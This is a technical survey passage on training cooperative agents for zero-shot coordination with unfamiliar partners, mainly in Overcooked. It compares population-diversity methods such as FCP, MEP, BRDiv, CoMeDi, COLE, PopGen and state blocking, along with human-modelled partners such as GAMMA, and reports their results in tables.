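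An agent with memory may still not learn to use it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a single best response to a large population can settle into a static policy that does tolerably with everyone. They demonstrate this in a 16-round signalling game. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other player either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes and scores 0, then learns the true number. Each training partner uses its own code for the numbers.

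A guesser that ignores earlier rounds does best by passing, because a blind guess loses half a point on average. A guesser that remembers them can work out the code. In the experiment, a single best response did about as well as Ni and colleagues' own method when there were few training partners, but fell behind as the number grew. They explain that a policy that ignores earlier rounds is easier to learn, so training can get stuck on it. FCP's scores in *Overcooked* did not fall as its population grew, but this doesn't show whether the cooperator was adapting to each partner or using one strategy that worked well enough with all of them.

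### When both players adapt

Suppose two copying agents play the lever game, one starting on lever 3 and the other on lever 7. In the second round each copies the other, so they swap levers and miss again. They keep swapping every round and never match. Copying agents score only if they happen to choose the same lever in the first round, so they earn 1.1 points on average, the same as two stubborn players.

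*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) compares this trap to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction. To escape it, each player can toss a coin in every round after a failed first one to decide between their own first choice and the other player's. With nine choices, the pair then needs 2 7/9 rounds on average to match. The paper proves that no other rule is faster on average for six or more choices, if the players share no names for the choices or for their own roles.

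The next table applies these rules to the illustration, assuming that players who toss a coin stop tossing once they match. If they fail to match in the first round, they have an even chance of matching in each later round, so they lose about one more round on average. Their expected score is 8.2 points out of ten.

| Agent's rule | With a partner who never changes | With a partner who copies | With a partner who tosses a coin |
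|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 1.1 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Copy the partner's last lever | 9.1 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Toss a coin | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

An agent that trains only with stubborn partners learns to copy them, because copying earns 9.1 and tossing a coin earns 8.2. It never encounters a situation where copying fails during training. In a mix of stubborn partners and copiers, tossing a coin earns more on average than copying once more than about one in nine partners is a copier.

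A partner with frozen weights could still copy its teammate's convention, because copying is itself a fixed rule. The difficulty is that FCP's partners are trained in self-play, where each agent plays with a copy of itself that shares its convention, so it has little reason to learn to switch. Once its weights are frozen, it can't learn to do so later.

Sriraman and colleagues tested what happens when partners can switch conventions. Their matching game lasted 20 trials, and each agent could see its partner's last three actions. When every convention earned the same reward, an FCP agent scored 95 out of 100 with fixed partners, which stuck to one convention. It scored 66 with adaptive partners, which had learned to follow some conventions but not all. An agent trained with both kinds of partner scored over 94 with the fixed partners and about 86 with the adaptive ones.

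FCP avoided this failure in a task where two players had to meet at one of several landmarks, scoring 89 with both fixed and adaptive partners. This may be because players approach a landmark gradually and can see how the other is moving, whereas in the matching game they choose at the same moment. *Overcooked* has elements of both, since cooks can see each other coming but can still step aside into the same square.

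FCP agents showed another weakness with adaptive partners when some conventions earned more reward than others. An FCP agent joined whatever its partner was doing, even if the partner could have switched to something better. When every convention was worth a different amount, it scored 24 with adaptive partners, while the agent that had trained with them scored about 52. Sriraman and colleagues describe FCP's behaviour as unconditional deference, but the agent isn't giving up any reward it expects. It has never met a partner who would switch, so it has no reason to expect that trying a better convention will earn it more. In the sense used here, it is following, with a mistaken idea of what its partner can do.

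Gessler and colleagues also tested FCP by pairing agents from separate training runs, so that both players had trained as cooperators. In two of their new kitchens, players have to work out a way to communicate during the game, using feedback on whether each delivered dish was correct. FCP pairs averaged 6 and 23 points in these kitchens. Ordinary self-play agents did worse with unfamiliar partners, averaging −81 and −30, but scored 145 and 194 with their own copies. FCP agents scored only 35 and 95 with their own copies. The researchers suggest that an FCP agent may be unfamiliar with its own copy's behavior, which would be expected if it had trained only with partners that do not adapt. They also used a fairly small population, so a larger one might have done better.

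Training with adaptive partners can't solve the problem completely, because there are too many ways to adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* for endlessly repeated matching games with three or more choices. For any learning rule, they construct a partner with whom the agent does worse in the long run than if it had stuck to one suitable choice from the start. With nine choices, the difference is about 0.3 points per round.

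In their proof, if the agent commits to one lever for good, its long-run average reward is the same whatever it did before. But the partner can keep increasing the time its own behaviour takes to settle, so the agent never learns what each lever is worth in the long run. Some ordinary ways of learning also cause growing delays. For example, if a partner pulls whichever lever the agent has pulled most often, an agent that has pulled one lever 100 times must pull another 101 times before the partner switches.

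This is a worst case, and a person in a kitchen is unlikely to behave like a partner built to defeat the agent. But people adapt during a game, so a frozen partner is probably a better model of how someone plays when they first meet an agent than of how they play ten minutes later. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) says that its simulated partners represent only people with fairly fixed habits who are meeting an agent for the first time, and it recommends further training with real people afterwards.

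### Limits that the designers acknowledge

Strouse and colleagues do not discuss the case where both players adapt, but they name several other limits. FCP needs a fixed reward, and if that reward fits badly with how people approach the task, the method may produce a poor partner. It also uses no human data that could reveal the mismatch. The team tested FCP on only one task, so their results can't show how well it would work on other tasks.

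The researchers are also concerned that choosing by hand what varies between partners, as they did, takes time and lets their own assumptions shape the cooperator. Thirty-two self-play runs were enough for these kitchens, but a more complex game might have so many reasonable strategies that covering them by varying the random seed would take an unrealistically large population. They suggest that training could instead reward partners for behaving differently from one another.

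## Methods for making training partners differ

Suppose one cook fetches onions along the left side of a kitchen and another along the right. Neither ever serves a soup, so the best response to both is to pick up a dish and serve. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) calls such differences superficial. An agent that can already cooperate with one of these cooks gains little from practising with the other.

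Using a different random seed for each partner doesn't prevent this. *PopGen* examined self-play agents in a game where two players score by meeting at any one of four landmarks. In each of five experiments, it trained four agents from different seeds. The four agents favoured 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one experiment they all favoured the same one. If each agent had picked a landmark at random, the average would have been 2.7, about the same. With random picks, it takes a little over eight runs on average to see all four landmarks. If there were 24 equally likely conventions, it would take about 91 runs to see them all.

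Researchers have therefore looked for ways to deliberately make training partners differ. Most of the methods below date from 2021 to 2024, and newer papers use several of them as baselines.

### Rewarding different actions

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, trains the partners together and pays them a bonus for variety. The bonus uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If each option *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

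H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A choice whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. At each step, a partner receives a reward of *r*ₜ + ηH(*b̄*), where H is entropy, *b̄* is the average of all the partners' action probabilities in that situation, and η sets the size of the entropy bonus.

This bonus has two parts. One is the average unpredictability of the individual partners. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners disagree:

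JSD(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) = H(*b̄*) − the average of H(*b*₁), …, H(*b*ₙ).

The divergence is 0 when all partners choose with the same probabilities. The table applies these definitions to two partners choosing a direction around the ring. A pair delivers ten soups if their directions match and none if they clash.

| The two partners | Average entropy of each | Jensen-Shannon divergence | MEP bonus, before scaling by η | Soups each delivers with its own copy |
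|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both walk clockwise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One walks clockwise, the other anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both toss a coin at the start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

MEP gives the same bonus to two partners that each choose randomly between two conventions as to two partners that each follow a different one. The reward for making soup still favors the second pair, because partners that choose randomly clash with their own copies half the time and so make less soup. But when random movement doesn't reduce the reward, such as while a soup is cooking, partners can earn the bonus by moving randomly, which teaches a cooperator little.

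The diversity bonus in Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), by Lupu and colleagues (2021), rewards only disagreement between partners. The method trains partners to maximise their self-play scores plus a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their trajectories, which are the full sequences of situations and actions in a game. Another setting, between 0 and 1, controls whether the divergence compares single actions, whole games, or something in between.

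The divergence still doesn't depend on whether a difference matters to a teammate. Rahman and colleagues saw this when they ran their own version of TrajeDi in a small kitchen where two chefs chop tomatoes and blend carrots. Some of the resulting partners kept putting an item on a counter and picking it up again, and others stopped working altogether. Partners trained independently, with no reward for diversity, finished the dish in 18 to 29 steps. TrajeDi's partners took between 53 and 233 steps at the three intermediate settings.

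MEP also did worse than Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in two later comparisons. In *PopGen*'s *Overcooked* tests, a cooperator trained with MEP partners averaged 34 points with unfamiliar partners, against 41 for FCP. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that MEP scored lower than FCP in the four kitchens they discuss in detail. However, MEP had only four training partners in both comparisons, while FCP had 12 in one and 30 in the other.

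### Rewarding incompatibility

If partners should call for different responses, training can reward that directly. Rahman and colleagues do so with a measure called Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv). Each partner *b*ᵢ trains alongside its own teammate *a*ᵢ, which learns to be its best response. The method then considers every pairing of a partner with a teammate and records the expected score as Cᵢⱼ = S(*b*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ). Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

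the sum of Cᵢᵢ over all *i*, plus the sum of (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ) over all *i* ≠ *j*.

The first part of the sum rewards partners that score well with their own teammates. The rest rewards a loss of score when partners swap teammates. In the ring, if both partners and their teammates walk clockwise, all four pairings deliver ten soups each, so swapping doesn't lower the score and the sum is 20. If one pair walks anticlockwise instead, the two swapped pairings deliver nothing and the sum rises to 60. A partner that also walks clockwise but wiggles adds no more to the sum than an exact copy of the clockwise partner would.

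Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in a five-by-five grid where two agents score by meeting in a corner. Two corners are worth 1 point and two are worth 0.75. With four partners to train, BRDiv could produce one for each corner, whereas one rival method produced several that went to the same corner. In a game where two agents collect three objects together, BRDiv's six partners learned the six possible orders of collection. Agents that trained with BRDiv's partners had the best overall scores with unfamiliar partners in both games. Across all the methods, populations with a higher BRDiv value tended to produce better cooperators (correlations of 0.77 and 0.80).

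In the corner game, BRDiv did not score highest with two of the hand-written test partners, though the differences were not significant. One of these partners walked towards its teammate, and the other headed for the corner nearest its teammate. Rahman and colleagues treat both as poor players, but both also wait for their teammate to lead, so a cooperator that has only learned to follow its partner may be badly prepared for them.

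BRDiv did worse than competing methods in the tomato-and-carrot kitchen when the test partners could do only part of the job, because its training partners were too good. They finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, since BRDiv's measure rewards each partner for scoring highly with its teammate. TrajeDi's slower partners gave a cooperator more practice at working alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that FCP loses much of its benefit without its half-trained checkpoints.

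### Partners that sabotage strangers

Learning Incompatible Policies (LIPO), by Charakorn and colleagues (2023), uses the same idea without a separate teammate for each partner. A partner *b* should score highly with its own copy and badly with the other members of the population. In its simplest form, with one other member *b*′, training maximises

S(*b*, *b*) − λS(*b*, *b*′),

where λ sets how much incompatibility counts.

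However, a partner can earn this reward without learning a new convention if it can recognise its own copy. Suppose *b*′ walks clockwise around the ring. A new partner could begin each game by stepping backwards. If the other cook steps backwards too, they both walk clockwise and deliver ten soups. If not, the new partner blocks the corridor for the rest of the game. By the formula, it is perfectly incompatible with *b*′. Yet a cooperator that trains with it learns to step backwards and then follow the same clockwise route as before, without ever meeting a partner that walks anticlockwise.

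Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi to discourage this. CoMeDi builds the population one partner at a time and compares each new partner with the existing one that it cooperates with best. It adds a reward for "mixed play" to the formula above. In a mixed-play game, the new partner and the existing one start out playing together. At a random step, the new partner takes control of both cooks, and only the soups delivered after that count.

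The following example uses the weights that *PopGen* took from the original CoMeDi software, 0.25 for incompatibility and 1 for mixed play. It assumes that the switch comes halfway through the game on average, so a pair that works well together delivers five soups after the switch.

| New partner's habit | Soups with its own copy | Soups with the clockwise partner | Total without mixed play | Total with mixed play |
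|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks clockwise | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Walks anticlockwise | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Sabotages strangers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The saboteur does as well as the partner with a new convention when mixed play is left out, but worst of all when it is included. When the saboteur takes over both cooks, neither has seen the password, so they block each other and deliver nothing. The anticlockwise partner clashes with *b*′ at first but works normally once it controls both cooks.

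Mixed play may not remove sabotage completely. A partner that kept giving the password throughout the game could recognise its copy soon after the switch and start cooking, losing only a little of the mixed-play reward. Whether sabotage persists therefore depends on how much reward is lost by giving the password and whether training finds this strategy.

CoMeDi also changes how the cooperator learns. The cooperator practises with a copy of itself and learns by behaviour cloning to predict what each partner does in self-play, rather than finding a best response to the partners. It can therefore pick up the population's conventions, but it never practises directly with the partners.

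### Giving partners different aims

All these partners still try to make as much soup as possible with somebody, but a person may have other preferences. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from a version of *Overcooked* in which a soup needs three onions or three tomatoes. An FCP agent that had settled on onion soup worked well with people who also made onion soup. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent disrupted their plan and the pair failed to complete the recipe.

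The example comes from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which introduced Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP). HSP gives each training partner a private reward of the form

*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ,

where *e*ₖ counts how often some event happens, such as putting a tomato in a pot or picking up a dish. The method draws the weights *w*ₖ at random. A large weight on tomatoes produces a cook who keeps adding tomatoes, and a negative weight on dishes produces one who leaves the serving to somebody else. Each such partner trains with a teammate that pursues the ordinary reward. The method then keeps the partners whose event counts differ most and trains the cooperator with them. The cooperator receives only the ordinary reward and never sees the weights. The paper reports higher scores than earlier methods with cloned human models and hand-written partners.

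HSP depends on the designer's list of events. For instance, if the list does not distinguish the two directions around the ring, random weights give a partner no reason to prefer either. Random weights can also produce aims that no person has, such as collecting dishes and never using them.

Training with a partner that has its own aims also doesn't teach the cooperator to respect them. If tomato and onion soup earn the same reward, the cooperator does best by helping with whichever soup the partner is cooking, but if the partner's preference leads to fewer soups, the cooperator is rewarded for working around it. In the terms used earlier, HSP can teach an agent to follow a wider range of people, but it doesn't teach deference.

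### Practising more with difficult partners

As with FCP, a cooperator can do best by ignoring a convention that few of its partners use. If only one partner in 16 walks anticlockwise around the ring, a cooperator that always walks clockwise averages 9.4 soups, compared with nine if it waits to see which way its partner walks.

MEP addresses this by ranking partners from easiest to hardest for the current cooperator and drawing each with a probability proportional to its rank. With 16 partners, the hardest appears in 16 of every 136 games, about 12% instead of 6%. This lowers the average for always walking clockwise to 8.8 soups, slightly below the average for waiting. But once the cooperator waits, all 16 partners are equally easy, so the ranking no longer makes the anticlockwise partner appear more often. Training may then drift back towards walking clockwise until that partner becomes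 difficult again.

Li and colleagues found another problem while studying MEP in *Overcooked*. As training went on, the partners' average score kept rising, but many of them still did better with earlier members of the population than with the newest ones. They call this cooperative incompatibility. Their framework, Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), adds agents to a population one at a time and trains each to cooperate well with those already there.

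Each round begins by playing all the agents against one another—or rather, with one another—to fill in a table of scores. From this table, COLE calculates how well each agent contributes to cooperation in the group. The main version uses the Shapley value, which averages how much a member adds when it joins groups of different sizes. COLE turns these values into a probability distribution φ that favours the agents with the lowest contributions. It then trains a new agent *s* to maximise

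the average of S(*s*, *p*) over partners *p* drawn from φ, plus αS(*s*, *s*).

The last term, weighted by α, keeps the new agent competent when it plays with a copy of itself. The new agent then joins the population, and the next round begins. To check whether the new agent has succeeded, Li and colleagues draw an arrow from each agent to the partner with which it scores best. Ideally, every arrow points to the new agent.

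The COLE paper proves that repeated rounds of training converge to an agent that the others prefer, at least among similar agents. The proof assumes that each round produces an agent near the top of the ranking by this preference, which training with neural networks doesn't guarantee. The paper reports that, in simulation, COLE outscored earlier methods when paired with those methods' agents and with a human proxy.

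A weakness of COLE's weighting is that an agent would appear difficult whether it cooperates badly because it uses an unusual convention or because it is useless. Practice with a saboteur or a broken agent teaches little. COLE partly guards against this with an extra term that favours agents it has seldom used, which stops a few difficult partners from dominating the training.

### Relabelling a partner's convention

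Sometimes one partner is enough to produce many. If an agent learns to drive among people who keep left, swapping left and right turns all of them into people who keep right. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* applies such swaps to training partners. For a population *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ and a set of symmetries φ, the cooperator *a* maximises

the average of S(*a*, φ(*b*ᵢ)) over all partners *b*ᵢ and symmetries φ.

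Here φ is a symmetry, as in Other-Play, not COLE's distribution over partners. In the game with ten levers, applying the symmetries to a partner that always pulls lever 4 gives nine partners, one for each of the equal levers. In Hanabi, reordering the five colours turns one set of colour conventions into 120.

Symmetry-breaking augmentation relabels other agents' conventions so that the cooperator learns to follow them, whereas Other-Play relabels the agent's own copy to discourage arbitrary conventions. The paper on symmetry-breaking augmentation reports better scores in Hanabi than previous ad hoc teamwork methods.

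The method can only produce differences that come from a symmetry. For example, mirroring a cook who only fetches onions yields another cook who only fetches onions. Like Other-Play, the method also depends on exact symmetries that the designer knows.

### Partners described in words

*PopGen*, published in October 2026, uses a large language model to create partners that a person would describe differently. The model writes many short descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot, and then selects the best. A second stage turns each selected description into a small program that controls the partner. Another model checks sample games to see whether the partner behaves as described. If it doesn't, the system revises the program, up to a fixed number of attempts.

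Partners matched their descriptions more often when the language model wrote programs for them than when it wrote rewards for them to learn from. The judge found the intended behaviour in 63% of *Overcooked* games with programs and 41% with rewards. An agent can evidently earn a reward without behaving as its designer intended.

The researchers tested cooperators with four hand-written cooks that had not appeared in training. One cook only loads the pot, another loads it and starts it cooking, and the other two only serve. This tests whether a cooperator does the work its partner leaves undone. The table gives the average reward per game in a single large room, which is not one of the five standard kitchens. These rewards include points for intermediate steps.

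| Method used to train the cooperator | Soups it serves when the partner loads and starts the pot | Onions it loads when the partner only fetches dishes and serves | Average team reward with all four cooks | Reward with the worst cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 8.1 | 5.2 | 121 | 31 |
| CoMeDi | 1.9 | 12.8 | 86 | 11 |
| Finished self-play partners | 5.6 | 0.0 | 63 | 0 |
| FCP | 3.0 | 0.0 | 41 | 0 |
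| MEP | 2.1 | 0.3 | 34 | 2 |

PopGen's cooperator serves when its partner loads and loads when its partner serves, while the other cooperators mostly do only one of these jobs. With the cooks who only serve, however, CoMeDi's cooperator loaded more than twice as many onions as PopGen's, and its team earned more than twice as much reward. PopGen's results also varied widely between training runs, and its lead over CoMeDi in average reward is within that variation.

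The cook who loads the pot but never starts it is a harder test, because someone has to press a button before the soup will cook. PopGen's cooperator pressed it 0.8 times per game on average and served 0.7 soups. It did better than the others but still mostly failed to press the button. Where it did succeed, it may not have identified its partner's role. An agent could fill the gaps by looking only at the kitchen, since an empty pot needs onions and a full one needs a dish whoever the partner is.

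The comparison with FCP is also less impressive than it looks. The 20 self-play agents that *PopGen* examined spent about 80% of their recorded task actions fetching onions and loading pots, and almost never served a soup, even when paired with copies of themselves. Strouse and colleagues' self-play agents made soup well. *PopGen* therefore shows that its partners are better than badly trained self-play partners, but not how they compare with well-trained ones. All the test partners were programs, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people.

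PopGen uses another model to convert descriptions into lists of numbers, then measures variety as the distance between them. This measure may again count superficial differences as variety. For example, "patiently carries onions" and "rushes onions to the pot" are different descriptions, but a cooperator may need to respond to both in the same way.

### Partners with part of the game closed off

Kang and colleagues need neither descriptions nor a list of events. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, picks a situation that occurred in earlier games and penalises a partner for coming near it. If *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next state and *z* is the blocked one, the partner's reward becomes

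*r*ₜ − α / (distance between *s*ₜ₊₁ and *z* + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that can't comfortably use the shortest route has to find another way to do the job. Blocking different situations thus produces partners with different routes, each of them reasonable given its penalty. The cooperator trains half the time with these partners and half the time with its own copy. It receives the ordinary reward and isn't told what is blocked.

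Some situations are too important to block. For example, a partner that avoids picking up plates will never serve anything. The method therefore estimates how much each block reduces the reward and gradually chooses the more harmful blocks less often.

Kang and colleagues tested the method in the standard kitchens and in a grid game where four agents start in the middle and must spread out to four different goals. The table shows average cross-play scores, where each method's agents play with agents from other runs of the same method.

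| Game | Self-play | MEP | FCP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, four goals | 77 | 128 | 236 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 83 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 143 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 205 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 43 | 140 | 160 |

In the fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, even plain self-play scored 499, so the results there hardly distinguish the methods. The scores in these tests are hard to compare directly because the partners differ from one column to the next. But state blocking also had the highest average when the researchers paired each method's agents with those of the other methods.

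The blocked partners account for much of the gain. In Counter Circuit, removing them cut the score from 168 to 38, and choosing blocks at random, without regard to the loss each one causes, cut it to 119. The cooperator also needs practice with a competent copy of itself; without that practice, the score fell to 69.

Some of the lead may come from tuning. The team chose the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured the same kind of cross-play score. It also trained FCP for 30 million steps, far fewer than Strouse and colleagues used. Blocked partners also take unusual routes, which lead to unusual situations. Training in those situations could by itself raise scores in the standard kitchens, where Gessler and colleagues traced most failures to unfamiliar situations. The game with four goals is better evidence that the method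 helps with conventions, since its main difficulty is deciding who goes where.

### What would count as enough

More variety among partners helps only up to a point. *PopGen* trained *Overcooked* cooperators with eight partners at a time but varied how many of the eight were different, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator failed almost completely with at least one of the four test cooks. With three or more, the worst result improved sharply. Adding a fourth raised the average reward by 34%, and more than four raised it little further.

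A natural explanation is that a few behaviours already call for most of the responses a cooperator needs in that kitchen. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2024), Rahman, Cui and Stone formalise this idea. A set of policies covers a range of partners if, for every partner *b* in that range, the set contains a policy *a* that maximises S(*a*, *b*). The smallest such set is the minimum coverage set. On this view, a training population is diverse enough when it includes at least one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set. Their method, L-BRDiv, searches for such partners, and they report that it outperformed earlier methods because it found fewer redundant partners.

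In the ring, if every partner keeps to one direction, the minimum coverage set has two members, however much the partners differ in other ways. In the corner game, it has four. The set grows if some partners are incompetent, because an idle cook requires a different response, doing the whole job alone. BRDiv tends to miss that response because it requires partners to score well. The diversity an agent needs therefore depends on which partners it will meet, and nobody has a complete list of the kinds of human partners.

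Covering every response isn't sufficient either, because the cooperator doesn't know which response is right for a stranger. In the ring, it does best by waiting to see which way the other cook goes. That policy is not a best response to either kind of partner, so it is not in the minimum coverage set.

The game with four goals suggests how large this gap can be. Four agents can divide four goals among themselves in 24 ways, but once three partners have settled on theirs, only one goal is left for the cooperator. If only the destination matters, the cooperator needs just four responses. FCP's partners came from ten self-play runs. If every division of the goals were equally likely, ten runs would have about a 78% chance of leaving each goal free at least once. Yet FCP scored only 236, against 957 for state blocking. Routes and timing probably matter too, since all four agents start on the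 same square and agents that try to enter the same square get sent back. That would make the true coverage set larger than four. It is also possible that FCP's cooperator had practised every response it needed but could not tell in time which one to use.

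## Training partners modelled on human players

People playing *Overcooked* are idle much of the time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) fitted a hand-built model of a cook to recorded human games, and the fitted model paused on about 60% of time steps. Training a partner to earn reward discourages pausing, because an idle step delays the next soup. A population of partners trained this way can therefore include many conventions but no partner that plays as slowly as a person.

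Recorded games contain habits like this, but recordings are scarce. Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 time steps of human play for each kitchen, whereas each of Strouse and colleagues' self-play runs lasted a billion steps. The methods below try to make good use of a small amount of human data.

### What a single cloned model gets wrong

The simplest approach, which Carroll and colleagues used, is to train the cooperator with one model cloned from recordings of human play, but a single clone poorly represents the range of human players.

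One problem is that the clone can drift, because it has learned only from situations that people reached. An odd move can take it somewhere the recordings don't cover, where its next prediction is little more than a guess and may take it further away. If it makes such a move on 1% of steps, the chance that it gets through a 400-step game without one is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or just under 2%. When their clones got stuck, Carroll and colleagues freed them with random moves, which weren't what a person would do either.

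A clone also mixes the habits of different people. Suppose half the recorded cooks always walk clockwise around the ring and half always walk anticlockwise. A model that is given only the cooks' current positions predicts best by assigning each direction a probability of one half. It may then set off one way and turn back, which neither group ever did. A cooperator can therefore learn little about where this partner will go next from where it has been.

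Finally, unlike people, a clone does not learn as it plays. In a trial reported in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), participants' scores rose from one game to the next, and about half of them described themselves as new to *Overcooked*.

### Testing agents one case at a time

Knott and colleagues first tried comparing agents by having them play with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed very large samples. Instead, they adapted unit tests from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right move is obvious and checks whether the agent makes it in time.

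Some tests change the kitchen, such as by leaving a finished soup on a counter for the agent to deliver. Others supply an awkward partner, such as a cook carrying soup who will not step aside, so the agent must. A third group requires the agent to notice what its partner has been doing. If the other cook has stopped moving, for example, the agent should take over that cook's work.

The researchers ran these tests in four new kitchens. They also measured average scores with ten clones and ten versions of the hand-built model as test partners. That model lists the jobs to be done, picks one and plans a route, with adjustable amounts of pausing, foresight and error. The table compares the best clone for each kitchen with the hand-built model fitted to human play.

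| Model of a human player | Tests with unusual kitchens | Tests with awkward partners | Tests that call for memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Hand-built model | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The average scores are close, but the clone failed nearly four in five of the tests with unusual kitchens. This is the drift problem again, which average scores largely hide. The agents trained by reinforcement learning also did poorly, with none passing more than 65% of the tests.

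An agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests by reacting to the state of the kitchen, without working out what sort of partner it has. The hand-built model at its most capable settings passed 75% of the memory tests, although it keeps no record of its partner except to detect when it is stuck.

Knott and colleagues then compared cooperators trained with one clone and with 20. Even though the single clone was the best of the 20, the cooperator trained with all of them did better on every kind of test and had a higher average score. There were too few games to clone each person separately, so all 20 clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seed. They presumably behaved differently mainly in situations that the recordings rarely covered. If so, the cooperator benefited from seeing more ways of behaving in those situations, not from seeing how more kinds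 of people play.

Another experiment suggests that unfamiliar situations are useful. Cooperators passed more tests of almost every kind when their training games began from situations taken from human recordings. Their average scores stayed the same if they trained with clones but fell if they trained with hand-built partners.

More variety did not always help. Training with twenty hand-built partners that had different settings was usually no better than training with one, and sometimes worse, possibly because the partners varied too much for the network to learn from in the time available. Training with a mixture of ten clones and ten hand-built partners gave a higher average score than training with twenty clones, but the test partners were the same mixture, and the whole gain came from one kitchen. Knott and colleagues call their conclusions about training methods preliminary.

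### GAMMA: one model that can play many partners

Liang and colleagues' method, Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA), deals with the blending problem by giving the cloned model an extra input, *z*, which is a list of 16 numbers that represents a player's style. Changing *z* produces a different partner, whose style stays consistent if *z* is fixed for the whole game. The set of all possible values of *z* is the model's latent space.

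The method starts with recorded two-player games, played either by people or by members of a simulated population. The researchers can generate any number of simulated games, and they recorded 100,000 for each population.

They then train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads part of a recorded game and estimates the player's *z*. The decoder receives *z* and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the next action. Training maximises the average over recorded games of

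Σₜ log *p*(actionₜ | *z*, earlier play) − β KL(*q*(*z* | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The sum rewards correct predictions. The decoder can predict a cook's next step more accurately if *z* reveals that this cook goes clockwise, so the encoder learns to put that information into *z*. In the other term, *q* is the encoder's estimate, N(0, I) is a standard bell curve centred on zero for each of the 16 numbers, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. This penalty packs the codes for different games closely around zero, so that a random draw of *z* probably lands near the code of some recorded game. If the weight β is too small, the codes have gaps between them where the decoder has learned nothing, and if it is too large, *z* carries no information and the decoder becomes an ordinary clone of all the players combined.

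The last stage trains the cooperator. Before each game, the program draws a random *z*, and the decoder uses it to play the partner until the game ends. Only the cooperator learns. Training adjusts its policy *a* to maximise the average of S(*a*, *b*_z) over random draws of *z*, where *b*_z is the partner that *z* produces. The objective is the same as in FCP, except that the partners come from an unlimited supply instead of a list of 96.

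Liang and colleagues argue that points between the recorded players act as new partners. As evidence, they reduce the 16 numbers to two and plot them, showing that the generated partners cover a larger area than the original population. But a larger area doesn't guarantee that the new partners play sensibly or need a different response. For example, a partner midway between a clockwise cook and an anticlockwise one could keep turning round.

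The simulated results are better evidence. The researchers built GAMMA models from three populations, made with FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, and compared each cooperator with one trained directly on the same population. With a human proxy as partner, GAMMA did as well or better in all six kitchens. Its lead was largest in the two kitchens that allow the most strategies, Counter Circuit and a new one called Multi-strategy Counter. But the FCP population came from only eight self-play runs. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP kept improving up to 32 runs, so training more partners might have produced some of the same gain.

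### Steering the model towards people

A GAMMA model trained on simulated games often imitates partners unlike any person. To correct this, Liang and colleagues run a small set of recordings of human play through the encoder and average the resulting codes to get *z̄*. They then draw partner codes from N(*z̄*, I) instead of N(0, I), which shifts the centre of the distribution but keeps its spread.

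For example, suppose one of the 16 numbers measures how slowly a cook plays, with zero as the average for the simulated population. If the people in the recordings average 1.5, moving the centre there raises the share of slower-than-average partners from 50% to about 93%. Estimating an average takes far less data than training a model, and the researchers assume only 20 to 50 human games. But an average can mislead. If half the people score +2 on some number and half score −2, their average is zero and the steering changes nothing.

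The researchers also continue training the decoder on the human games, so that each *z* produces more human-like actions. Retraining the encoder as well made early versions worse in Multi-strategy Counter, where the researchers had few recordings. They suspected the model was memorising those few games, and a larger β mostly solved the problem.

In the simulated Counter Circuit kitchen, the steered version learned faster than a cooperator trained with a single clone, but its final score was no higher. This test favoured the cooperator trained with a clone, because the test partner was also a clone. The steered version did better with self-play partners that neither had trained with. The simulations therefore couldn't show which was the better partner for people, but in a later trial the steered version had the highest average score in both kitchens tested.

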